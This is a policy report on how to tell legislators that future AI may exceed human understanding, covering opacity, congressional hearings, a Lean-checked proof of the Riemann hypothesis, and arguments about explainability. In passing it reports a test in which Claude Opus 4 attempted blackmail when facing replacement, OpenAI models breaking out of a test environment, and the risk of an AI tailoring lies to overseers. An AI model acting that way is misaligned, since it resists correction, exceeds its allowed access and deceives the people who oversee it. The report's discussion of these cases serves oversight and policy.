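# How to tell policymakers that future AI may exceed human understanding

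## The claim and the people who must act on it

Researchers sometimes tell governments that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do things that people cannot follow, check or foresee. This report calls any such statement an incomprehensibility claim. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed by mathematicians and novelists. Members of the United States Congress now hear it at hearings, from company executives and from researchers who have quit those companies, and must decide what, if anything, to do about it. People use the claim to mean different things, such as that people cannot foresee a system's moves or that they cannot check its answers. But most current versions rely on one fact about how companies make AI systems.

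### Why the makers cannot read their own systems

In ordinary software, a programmer writes every instruction. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, somebody wrote the code for that, and an engineer can read it to see why the app behaves as it does.

The companies behind today's chatbots work differently. They set up a model, which is a very large collection of numbers joined by fixed arithmetic, and feed it text. The model guesses the next word. A training program compares the guess with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers so that the next guess will be slightly better. After an enormous number of adjustments, the model can summarise a contract or write working code. Engineers chose the arithmetic, the data and the rule for adjusting the numbers, but nobody chose the numbers themselves, and no document explains what any one of them is for. The *International AI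 Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of such models as "poorly understood". In a passage highlighted by Computer Weekly, the report adds that even developers often find it hard to predict how models will gain new abilities.

A system is opaque when people cannot read its inner workings, even if its outputs are easy to judge. For example, a model that names the capital of Texas is opaque, but anyone with an atlas can check its answer.

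A much-repeated comparison comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who likes to say that AI systems are grown more than they are built. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, compares this to gardening, where the gardener chooses the species, soil and trellis but cannot say where each leaf will grow. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is describing his own company's product. His essay also shows that these systems are only partly opaque. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features" (patterns inside a model that match a recognisable concept) in one medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. They could also follow a few chains of reasoning from start to finish, such as "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years such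 methods would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models. A speaker can therefore tell a legislator that the makers cannot read their systems now, but the evidence does not support the much bigger claim that nobody ever will.

The opacity of AI models also makes it harder to warn people about the risks it creates. Amodei wrote that because researchers cannot look inside a model and catch it planning something harmful, they fall back on theoretical arguments, which some people find thoroughly compelling and others find laughable.

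### From Good and Vinge to Congress

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, made the founding argument in 1965. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

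Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned this into a claim about the limits of foresight. Vinge argued that once machines exceed human intelligence, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers, who extrapolated for a living, had been the first to sense an opaque wall across the future. A friend had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, writing that an arrival before 2005 or after 2030 would be a surprise. Vinge also wrote that if the whole idea was wrong, improvement in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s.

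Vinge had almost no advice for governments. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, automation's competitive advantage was so great that banning it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, but conceded that the right way to do so might not be clear.

Members of the House heard the claim on 25 June 2025, at a Select Committee on China hearing on how America could outpace China in AI (*Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge*, 2025). In written testimony posted by the U.S. House of Representatives, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official and president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, told them that the country was in two races. The first, for commercial and military advantage, was familiar. The second, which he called "harder to wrap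 our heads around", was a race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in which humanity was running against time and its own creation. Beall gave no date or probability, and said at the hearing that nobody knew the timeline. According to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), he compared the future gap between AI and people to the gap between people and snails. He also called the making of AI systems "alchemy", with no science behind it, which goes further than Amodei's account. His main request was modest by comparison. He wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for the risk of losing control of them and for their use as weapons.

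Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, did give the same committee a date, saying that companies could build "powerful AI", something like a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. Clark also described an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 work as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs the model tried blackmail. Clark said that the set-up was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in real use.

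The members' questions are the useful part of the transcript for anyone who has to give such testimony. Neal Dunn asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark answered that the companies study these behaviours and publish what they find, but Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". Ro Khanna asked how soon the government needed its safety tests, and Clark said within a year. Nathaniel Moran asked where the red line was, and Beall put it at the point where an AI system can build its own successors. The three members had asked about likelihood, timing and observable signs. A busy legislator can evidently understand the basic idea of opacity, since Moran explained it to the room roughly correctly. He said that programmers used to write each rule, and now the system in effect writes its own.

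By the following spring, the worry had reached a committee with no special interest in China. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news account carried by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April 2026. Members raised federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, faked pornography, energy use and AI in the war with Iran. Then Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put guardrails in place before a disaster was under way. Beall was there again, this time warning that the country could lose its competitive edge. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us."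 But he said people need to know much more about how the models work, and he urged serious federal funding for AI safety research, which people who do fear that outcome also want.

### What a policymaker can do with it

A policymaker who hears the claim has five broad choices: fund something, require something of the companies, forbid something, prepare for things going wrong, or wait. Congress faced all five in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and a researcher named Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) lists the responses. One bipartisan bill would require developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their most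 powerful systems. Senators were working on another that would make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency legislation would lose the race to China.

These choices call for different information, and a warning that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

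| Action | Timing | Likelihood | Observable signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research or testing | A rough idea will do, but tests and expert staff take years to build | A small chance of great harm can justify the cost | Few at first; finding them is part of what the money buys |
| Require tests, reports or an off-switch | A date by which the rule must bind | High enough to justify the burden on every company covered | A measurement that an inspector can take |
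| Forbid or pause | Fairly exact: too early gives up benefits, too late stops nothing | High, or a harm so great that a modest chance suffices | A line that a court could recognise |
| Prepare for failure | The likely years, for budgets and drills | Modest, since many plans also serve other emergencies | Early signs that would put the plan into action |
| Wait | How long better evidence will take to arrive | Low for as long as the wait lasts | An event, agreed in advance, that ends the wait |

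Beall's testimony fits the first row well. Someone who does not know when the danger will come can sensibly ask for money to find out. The same testimony could not support a ban, because a legislator could not use it to define what the ban would cover or when it should start. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who once forecast AI progress for OpenAI, asked for more and gave more detail to support it. He told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 percent chance of companies automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Humans would then resemble a board of directors over a company made up entirely of AIs, relying on AI-generated explanations to know what was going on. Kokotajlo wanted the companies to be far more transparent and to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to something like 10 percent. If the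 companies really slowed down, the sign would be a downward bend in the trend lines of progress towards automated research.

Waiting may be the choice that requires the most information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers, suggests questions for anyone who brings a proposal. Two of them bear on whether to wait: what evidence would change your mind about this risk, and do you expect that evidence to arrive before the chance to act has gone? A legislator who cannot answer the second question has no grounds for thinking it is safe to wait.

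### Credibility and precision

Credibility is how knowledgeable and honest an audience thinks a speaker is. A sentence is more precise the more it rules out, by specifying what will happen, when, how likely it is, and how anyone could tell. Here is one warning written two ways, both invented for illustration.

> Advanced AI may soon make decisions that people cannot understand.

> There is a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 a leading AI company will release a model with design changes that none of its staff can explain without asking an AI.

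Nothing could prove the first sentence wrong, because "may" allows for the thing not happening and "soon" sets no deadline. If people still understand everything in 2040, the speaker can say that the change is still coming. The same vagueness makes the sentence no help in deciding what to do, since a committee could read it as support for any row of the table, including the last. The second sentence gives the committee a date to work back from and something to check, since an inspector can question the staff. But the forecast event may not happen by that date, and although a single miss does not refute a 60 percent forecast, a hostile questioner in January 2029 is unlikely to dwell on that.

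Good's 1965 proviso about docility had no date, and people can still argue about it. His forecast for the twentieth century had one and failed, though Vinge thought the underlying argument worth repeating 28 years later. Vinge and Good were both mathematicians, and politicians may be less forgiving. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This is one lawmaker's view, and the complaint was about how extreme the prediction was. Coxon's warning was not especially exact, since it said "could" and gave a deadline several years off, so it isn't clear that making it vaguer would have helped.

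Some politicians do shift their attention, for whatever reason. In June 2025, Khanna spent much of his time on jobs. By September 2026, he was the senior Democrat on the same China committee and, as IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports, was writing to three Chinese AI companies about superintelligence and emergency "kill switches" and asking the Director of National Intelligence for two formal assessments of the threat.

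A speaker can put the claim to people like Khanna or Dunn in four forms.

- In a general warning, the speaker describes the danger in words with no number or date, as Beall did with the second race.
- In a numerical forecast, the speaker attaches a probability and a date to a stated event, as Kokotajlo did with automated AI research.
- In a scenario exercise, people write a possible future as a story or act it out as a game in order to think through decisions; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four written scenarios, from stagnation to sharply faster progress.
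- In a test result, the speaker reports what an existing system did under stated conditions, as Clark did with the blackmail experiment.

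## Deciding which claim is being made

"AI will be beyond human understanding" is too loose a phrase to use in a warning. It can mean that people cannot read a system's workings, follow its reasons, check its results or foresee its actions. It can also mean that they could never understand the system, however long they tried. Witnesses shift between these meanings. When Mark Beall compared people to snails, he implied that they could never understand. Daniel Kokotajlo described a human board of directors that depends on AI-written explanations, which is a case of people who cannot follow the reasons or check the results by themselves. Nathaniel Moran's summary, that the system in effect writes its own rules, was only about its workings.

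Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Physicists can write the complete equations for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), but they cannot predict where it will be in a few minutes. Anyone can check a finished sudoku without knowing how the solver found the numbers. Evidence for one claim is therefore often not evidence for another, and each raises a different question for a government.

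| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot read the system's workings | Developers say what a chosen part of the model does, and altering that part proves them wrong | An outside team studies the model's numbers and names a fault that later testing confirms | Should the law require inspection of models, or only tests of how they behave? |
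| People cannot follow its reasons | Specialists study its full argument for months and still cannot use the idea on a similar problem | Specialists write an account that their students can use | Which decisions must come with reasons that the person affected can follow? |
| People cannot check its results | Reviewers miss errors that somebody planted on purpose | Reviewers working separately, or simple programs, catch the planted errors | Where may an agency rely on an AI's answer, and who does the checking? |
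| People cannot foresee its actions | Engineers who know the system write down what it will do in a new situation and are usually wrong | Their written predictions usually come true | What limits must be in place before anyone switches it on? |
| People could never understand it, even in principle | A proof, from assumptions that fit real people and machines, that no explanation can succeed | People come to understand a system that the claim covers | Is research into understanding AI worth paying for? |

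No experiment can establish the claim in the bottom row, because people who have failed to understand something so far may still succeed later.

The evidence for the claim about workings depends on the size of the system. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. When they analysed the trained network, they found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle, a method nobody had taught it. So people can sometimes understand a network completely. But this one was small and simple, and the researchers could decode it only because they already knew the mathematics it used. Nobody has done the same for a large commercial model, although Anthropic has found millions of recognisable features in one.

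### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A recent event in mathematics shows the difference between following a proof and checking it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it had become perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which have no factors except one and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula for how many to expect. Below one million, the formula gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis is that the primes never stray too far from the expected pattern, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

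Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write out a proof in steps so small that a program can confirm each one. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Experts usually take months or years to check a paper on a problem this hard, but checking the Lean code took a day. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) explains that this is because the software only has to confirm that each step follows from the one before, not understand the argument or find it persuasive.

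The checkers also knew in advance what they had to establish. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, had posted four questions to ask of any such proof eight days before the release, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built up.)

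- Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean accepts it without errors? Dozens of people ran it, and they all got the same proof file.
- Does it prove that statement, and not something similar? Volunteers put the statement in a file of its own and used two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge's code proved. They matched.
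- Could the proof be exploiting a bug in Lean? Volunteers exported the raw proof and ran it through several checking programs, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages. Two of these come with their own mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one. The exported file was inert, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have affected the checks.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and said they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. Nobody had yet done that work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a blunter remark Buzzard made to The Register: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

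A chain of correct steps can prove a result without giving anyone an idea of what makes it work. This may seem odd to people outside mathematics, since a proof is supposed to show why something is true. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper is a small example. Each line follows from the one above, but at the end nobody could say why the seventh digit is a 4, except by pointing to the working.

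That same week, a proof that experts could read failed. Alessandro Masullo had spent years on his own proof of the hypothesis, and on the day of Alpöge's release a colleague posted Masullo's 940-page draft, which Masullo considered far from ready. It was written in ordinary mathematical prose, and about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements false as printed, and that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. The proof Alpöge released held up, although nobody had read it through.

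Automatic checking still needs people who know the subject. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Park describes how one research team used an automated system to translate the disproof into Lean. The disproof relied on mathematics that was not in the library, so the system filled the gap with placeholders, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. A second team finished the translation only by assuming the two deepest results it needed. Buzzard's questions are meant to catch such failures. An official who hears only that "the computer checked it" should ask what it checked and who confirmed that this was the right thing to check.

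The bigger limit is that most of what governments want from AI is not mathematics. Experts agreed on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, but there is no such statement for a claim like "this hospital plan will save lives." Reviewers can test some predictions behind the plan and wait to see how others turn out, but they cannot have a program certify every step. Park wants governments to require AI systems doing consequential reasoning to put the claims a decision depends on into machine-checkable form, but admits that a valid proof may still start from false premises or answer a badly chosen question. The proposal would work much better for a claim that a piece of software can never leak a password than for an unemployment forecast.

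### A joke about the number of pages

Most of the public first heard about the proof through an incorrect page count. In his announcement, Alpöge said he was releasing only Lean code because the written version, which he called a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'", ran to more than 250,000 pages. Readers could easily believe this because 17 million lines of code had just appeared. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported the page count as fact the same day in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and TechSpot repeated it three days later.

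Emerald Book's *250,000-Page Math Slop* (2026) went further and cited the page count as evidence that Anthropic had not solved the problem at all, since no human could read or check so many pages. The website published this on 21 November, about two hours after the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the proof was correct. The argument would have failed even if the page count had been right, because the volunteers checked the code rather than the pages. Emerald Book had wrongly assumed that a proof too long to read was impossible to check.

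On 23 November, Alpöge admitted that the 250,000-page figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his post on X, "I find big number extremely hilarious," and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. The Taiwanese daily 自由時報 (Liberty Times) reported in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！* (2026) that Alpöge apologised and said he had expected mathematicians to see the humour. Some of them may have, but journalists had no way of knowing that a precise-looking figure in a serious announcement was a joke. The Register's story with Buzzard's remark came out the day after the admission, and its web address still contains the 250,000-page figure.

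The damage was small because the Lean code was public and anyone could run it. But when a witness gives a committee a careless figure about the inner workings of a company's unreleased model, most people in the room cannot check it, and those who repeat it will probably leave out any qualification that came with it. A witness who only means "very long" does less harm by saying so than by giving a number.

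### Understanding that comes afterwards

Buzzard was wise to add "at the minute". McBurnett lists what happened within about ten days of the release. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times shorter, and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, published a 265-page exposition that three AI systems wrote under his direction, then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude, that identifies exactly which steps are still taken on trust. These documents don't show that mathematicians now understand the proof, because AI systems wrote much of the text and people still have to absorb it. But the claim that "people cannot follow its reasons" was much stronger on 20 November than on the 30th, so a speaker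 who makes it should say when it was true.

Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, had argued in a public lecture that summer that his profession should prepare for this kind of work, though he had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved for much longer. McBurnett quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians should put less weight on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", meaning explaining, refereeing and publishing results, and finding each one "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thought finding the right proof was the most valuable part. Mathematical institutions such as journals and prizes developed when proofs were scarce, and Tao expected proofs to become abundant. He called AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

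Tao sees a lack of understanding as a backlog that people can work through if someone pays them. Park argues that the United States is losing the people who would do this work. In 2025 the government proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but several universities froze hiring or admitted fewer doctoral students. When the OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day, checking the argument and explaining it in human terms. Park is a mathematician asking for money for mathematics, which is a reason for some caution about his argument. Still, his example of the companion paper shows what policymakers would be paying for if they decided that following an AI's reasons was worth the cost.

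Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has always been something people can share and understand. A proof is special because its readers don't have to take anybody's word for the result. In principle, any mathematician can check the argument alone and see that it is right. De Toffoli and Duede think this has gone missing, and that digesting the proof later does not excuse its absence. They accept that in practice mathematicians rely on colleagues for results outside their own field, and that ordinary published proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. A formal proof gets rid of the gaps, but people who can't understand it must trust the programs that checked it and the people who wrote those programs.

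This bears on what people have gained from knowing the Riemann hypothesis, which is true whether or not anyone finds the proof satisfying. The argument is persuasive as a description of mathematical practice, but the two kinds of trust differ less than De Toffoli and Duede's title suggests. Very few people can check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem themselves either, and several independent checking programs are arguably more reliable than a handful of tired referees.

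The objection is stronger outside mathematics. A citizen who loses a benefit because of an AI's decision wants to be able to dispute the reasons, and hearing that a program has confirmed the decision is little comfort. Park makes a similar point about the courts, arguing that no institution can stand behind a verdict that no human understands. A government could therefore reasonably accept checked but unexplained results in, say, engineering while refusing them in sentencing.

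### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which also describes working with a partner whose moves he could not foresee. Alpöge had steered the work towards combining two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument needed a long chain of repeated operations called theta lifts, and for a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain as long as the square root of X. Alpöge wrote that this would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" He had not seen the step coming but found it natural once he saw it, which shows that people can fail to foresee an action and still follow the reason for it afterwards.

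Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, coined the term "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge, for a more specific situation. It describes cases where we can predict that a more capable agent will succeed, but not what it will do. In chess, for example, a novice can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

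Chess players have ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. The usual formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If the stronger player is ahead by *d* points, her expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is one tenth, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so a world-class player rated 2800 should score about 99 points over a hundred games against a good club player rated 2000.

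The club player can be almost certain of the result, but he cannot write down his opponent's next twenty moves. If he could reliably do that, he could play those moves himself and would be as strong as she is. Some of her moves will still be easy to guess, because many positions have only one sensible reply. But if she is the stronger player, he must fail to predict at least some of the moves that matter.

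Vinge himself made a bleaker claim, that people would have to throw away their models of the world once machines surpassed them. Vingean uncertainty still leaves them with one useful prediction. A policymaker could plan around "we don't know how it would get past our security, but we expect that it would", which is much more definite than "anything might happen".

A witness who borrows the chess comparison should check whether the features that make the prediction possible in chess also hold for AI. Chess ratings summarise real games, often hundreds for each player, and nobody has a record like that for an AI system that does not exist yet. Everyone also knows what a chess player is trying to do. To predict that a future AI will succeed, a speaker has to say what it will succeed at, and a large part of the dispute about AI risk is whether such a system will have goals that people would object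 to.

In chess, both players also start with the same pieces. If the stronger player gives up her queen before the first move, the formula no longer applies, and with a big enough handicap a weak player beats a champion. A government may be able to handicap an AI in a similar way by limiting which networks it can reach, how much computing power it gets and who can shut it down. It would be useful for a committee to know how large a handicap would be enough against a system of a given ability, but this can't be worked out from the chess comparison. A speaker who uses the comparison to suggest that people are bound to lose is assuming that people will start with no advantage.

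### Whether anyone could ever understand

The best-known attempt to show that people will never fully understand advanced AI comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His 2019 paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defines two terms. Unexplainability means that, for certain decisions of an intelligent system, it is impossible to give an explanation that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand a 100 percent accurate explanation of certain decisions. The first is a limit on what the AI can explain, and the second is a limit on what people can understand. Yampolskiy treats unpredictability separately, as the table above does.

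Yampolskiy's argument for unexplainability draws on the theory of data compression. A decision depends entirely on the model and the data it received, which can be written together as one long string of ones and zeros. Giving someone the whole string would be accurate but useless, since it would only be a copy of the system. An explanation has to be shorter and still keep everything relevant to the decision. Yampolskiy treats this as the same task as compressing a file without losing any of its contents, which is provably impossible for some files.

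Counting proves that almost all strings are nearly incompressible, whatever the method, though Yampolskiy does not work through the numbers. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits (ones and zeros). Shortening one by at least 10 bits means replacing it with a string of at most 10 bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 of those, including the empty string. Each short string can stand for only one long string, because otherwise nobody could tell which one to restore. So at most 2,047 of the 20-bit strings, fewer than 1 in 512, can be shortened that much. The same limit holds for any length *n* of at least 10 bits, because there are 2^(*n*−9) − 1 short strings for 2^*n* long ones.

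The counting is correct, but it doesn't establish the conclusion, because it covers all possible strings and nearly all of those are random noise. A trained model is not noise, since training fits its numbers to patterns in the data. Ordinary English text, which is also full of patterns, typically compresses to less than half its size. Length also doesn't determine how hard something is to understand. No program can shorten a long list of random telephone numbers by much, yet nobody finds such a list mysterious, while a one-line equation can take years to understand.

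A bigger problem is that, by the definition, the demand for 100 percent accuracy makes even small, ordinary systems that banks can run today unexplainable. In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans based on a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank tells an applicant all hundred facts and their weights, she learns nothing useful. If it tells her only the one or two most important, the explanation is inaccurate, because the others also counted and might have changed the result.

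Yampolskiy acknowledges that people fail the test too. Hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face. In experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, the patients often made up reasons for what they had just done. Yampolskiy concludes that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. If he is right, future AI will be unexplainable in the same sense as the loan officer it replaces, and telling legislators this gives them no reason to treat future systems differently from present ones.

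Governments can regulate decisions without requiring a full explanation of them. American lenders must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons, but the law does not require a complete account of the loan officer's thinking. If a neural network made the decision, the bank can also rerun the application with a higher salary. This shows exactly whether the higher salary would have changed the result, which is less than a full explanation but probably what the applicant cares about. Yampolskiy considers an AI that would make only decisions it could explain, but rejects the idea because such a system would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. A legislator may disagree, since accepting slightly worse loan decisions in exchange for reasons that people can dispute is an ordinary political choice that the mathematics doesn't rule out.

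Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility applies specifically to future systems, because it depends on how far ahead of people they are. An adult who explains where babies come from to a five-year-old talks about a seed and an egg and leaves out DNA. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest adult to be at least as wide, so people would get similarly simplified explanations. He also points out that a system able to tailor an explanation to its listener could tailor a lie just as well. This is a serious worry for Kokotajlo's board of directors, and the board would have it even if every true explanation were simple. Yampolskiy is less convincing when he suggests that people can't grasp any concept that would need an IQ above 250 because nobody has ever scored that high. IQ tests rank people against one another and don't measure how hard ideas are.

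David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, and that no higher kind of explanation is beyond the human brain. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out the same steps, only more slowly. A machine might think faster or hold more in mind at once, but he argues that people can make up for both with tools, as they already do with writing and calculators.

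One objection is that carrying out steps is different from understanding them. A patient clerk could confirm all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof by hand and learn nothing about prime numbers. Deutsch does not claim that carrying out steps is enough. He thinks people come to understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and he sees no limit to what they can understand this way. Another objection challenges the starting point, because real people tire, die and have limited paper. Yampolskiy's paper cites work that models what people can compute in practice as far more restricted than what an ideal computer can.

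The little evidence available leans towards Deutsch. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that many people had expected a proof to require a deep new insight, but that mathematicians have so far found nothing in this one beyond existing kinds of mathematics. Researchers have also taught chess grandmasters a few ideas from a program that plays far better than they do. But these systems may be far less capable than the ones Yampolskiy has in mind, so a few successes can't settle the matter.

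A speaker who says people will "never" understand AI takes on a heavy burden of proof. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people call something "impossible" to mean either that somebody has proved it from stated assumptions or that "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky was writing about whether anyone could build a friendly AI, but the distinction applies here too. He added that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach that anyone will ever think of, so a single success refutes it. Most witnesses who make this claim to a committee can support only the weaker meaning, and the committee may well hear the stronger one.

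For a government, how long it takes to understand an AI's reasoning probably matters more than whether understanding it is possible. Mathematicians can spend ten years on Alpöge's proof because the theorem will still be true, but an official has to decide by a deadline whether to follow an AI's recommendation, and the company may have replaced the model before anyone works out how it reached its answer. Deutsch could accept the claim that nobody will be able to follow the system's reasons in the time available, and a committee could test it by giving specialists the system's reasoning and a deadline.

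## General warnings in words

Warnings that reach politicians are rarely as specific as "specialists could not follow this system's reasoning before the deadline." In September 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a British lawmaker who wants to ban superintelligent AI and called it "a force so uncontrollable" that building it in the UK would jeopardise national security. The same month the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, promised to stop the building of "machines humans cannot control". The investor Ian Hogarth had already popularised the phrase "God-like AI" in a 2023 newspaper article, and Axios used the word "unknowable".

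Words such as "uncontrollable" and "God-like" blur claims that a legislator needs to keep apart. Failing to control something is different from failing to understand it. Meteorologists understand hurricanes fairly well but cannot stop them, while a rider can control a horse with very little idea of what it is thinking. Calling AI "uncontrollable" therefore doesn't mean that people will be unable to understand it, although speakers often treat the two claims as the same. "God-like" is even less precise. Hogarth used it for a computer that learns on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. A listener could easily believe that a computer will learn on its own but doubt that it could transform the world.

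### A sentence that almost anyone could sign

The best-known general warning about AI is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories, including leading AI scientists and the heads of the biggest AI companies, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

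The 22-word sentence is short enough to quote in full in a news story or a speech. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated its wording in September 2023. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the question of whether AI threatens human existence also came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the UK's AI summit in November 2023. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war probably helped, since it gives officials a rough idea of how seriously to take the risk, and which existing problems to group it with, before anyone has produced a numerical estimate.

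The sentence is easy to sign because it omits details that experts may disagree about. Scientists can sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 50 percent, and whether they are thinking of 2030 or 2100. They also needn't agree on how AI would kill everyone, or on whether people's failure to understand it would have anything to do with it. A long list of signatures therefore shows that many experts think the risk deserves attention, but it shows almost nothing about how big they think the risk is.

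The statement also names no action, so politicians can supply their own. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules drawn up by AI companies in the United States seconds later. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March of that year cites similar warnings, and would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. Such warnings have therefore been used to support both self-regulation and a moratorium. Naming no action is a minor fault in a sentence meant to get a subject onto the agenda, which the 2023 statement did, but it becomes a problem when a committee asks the witness which of the two policies she wants.

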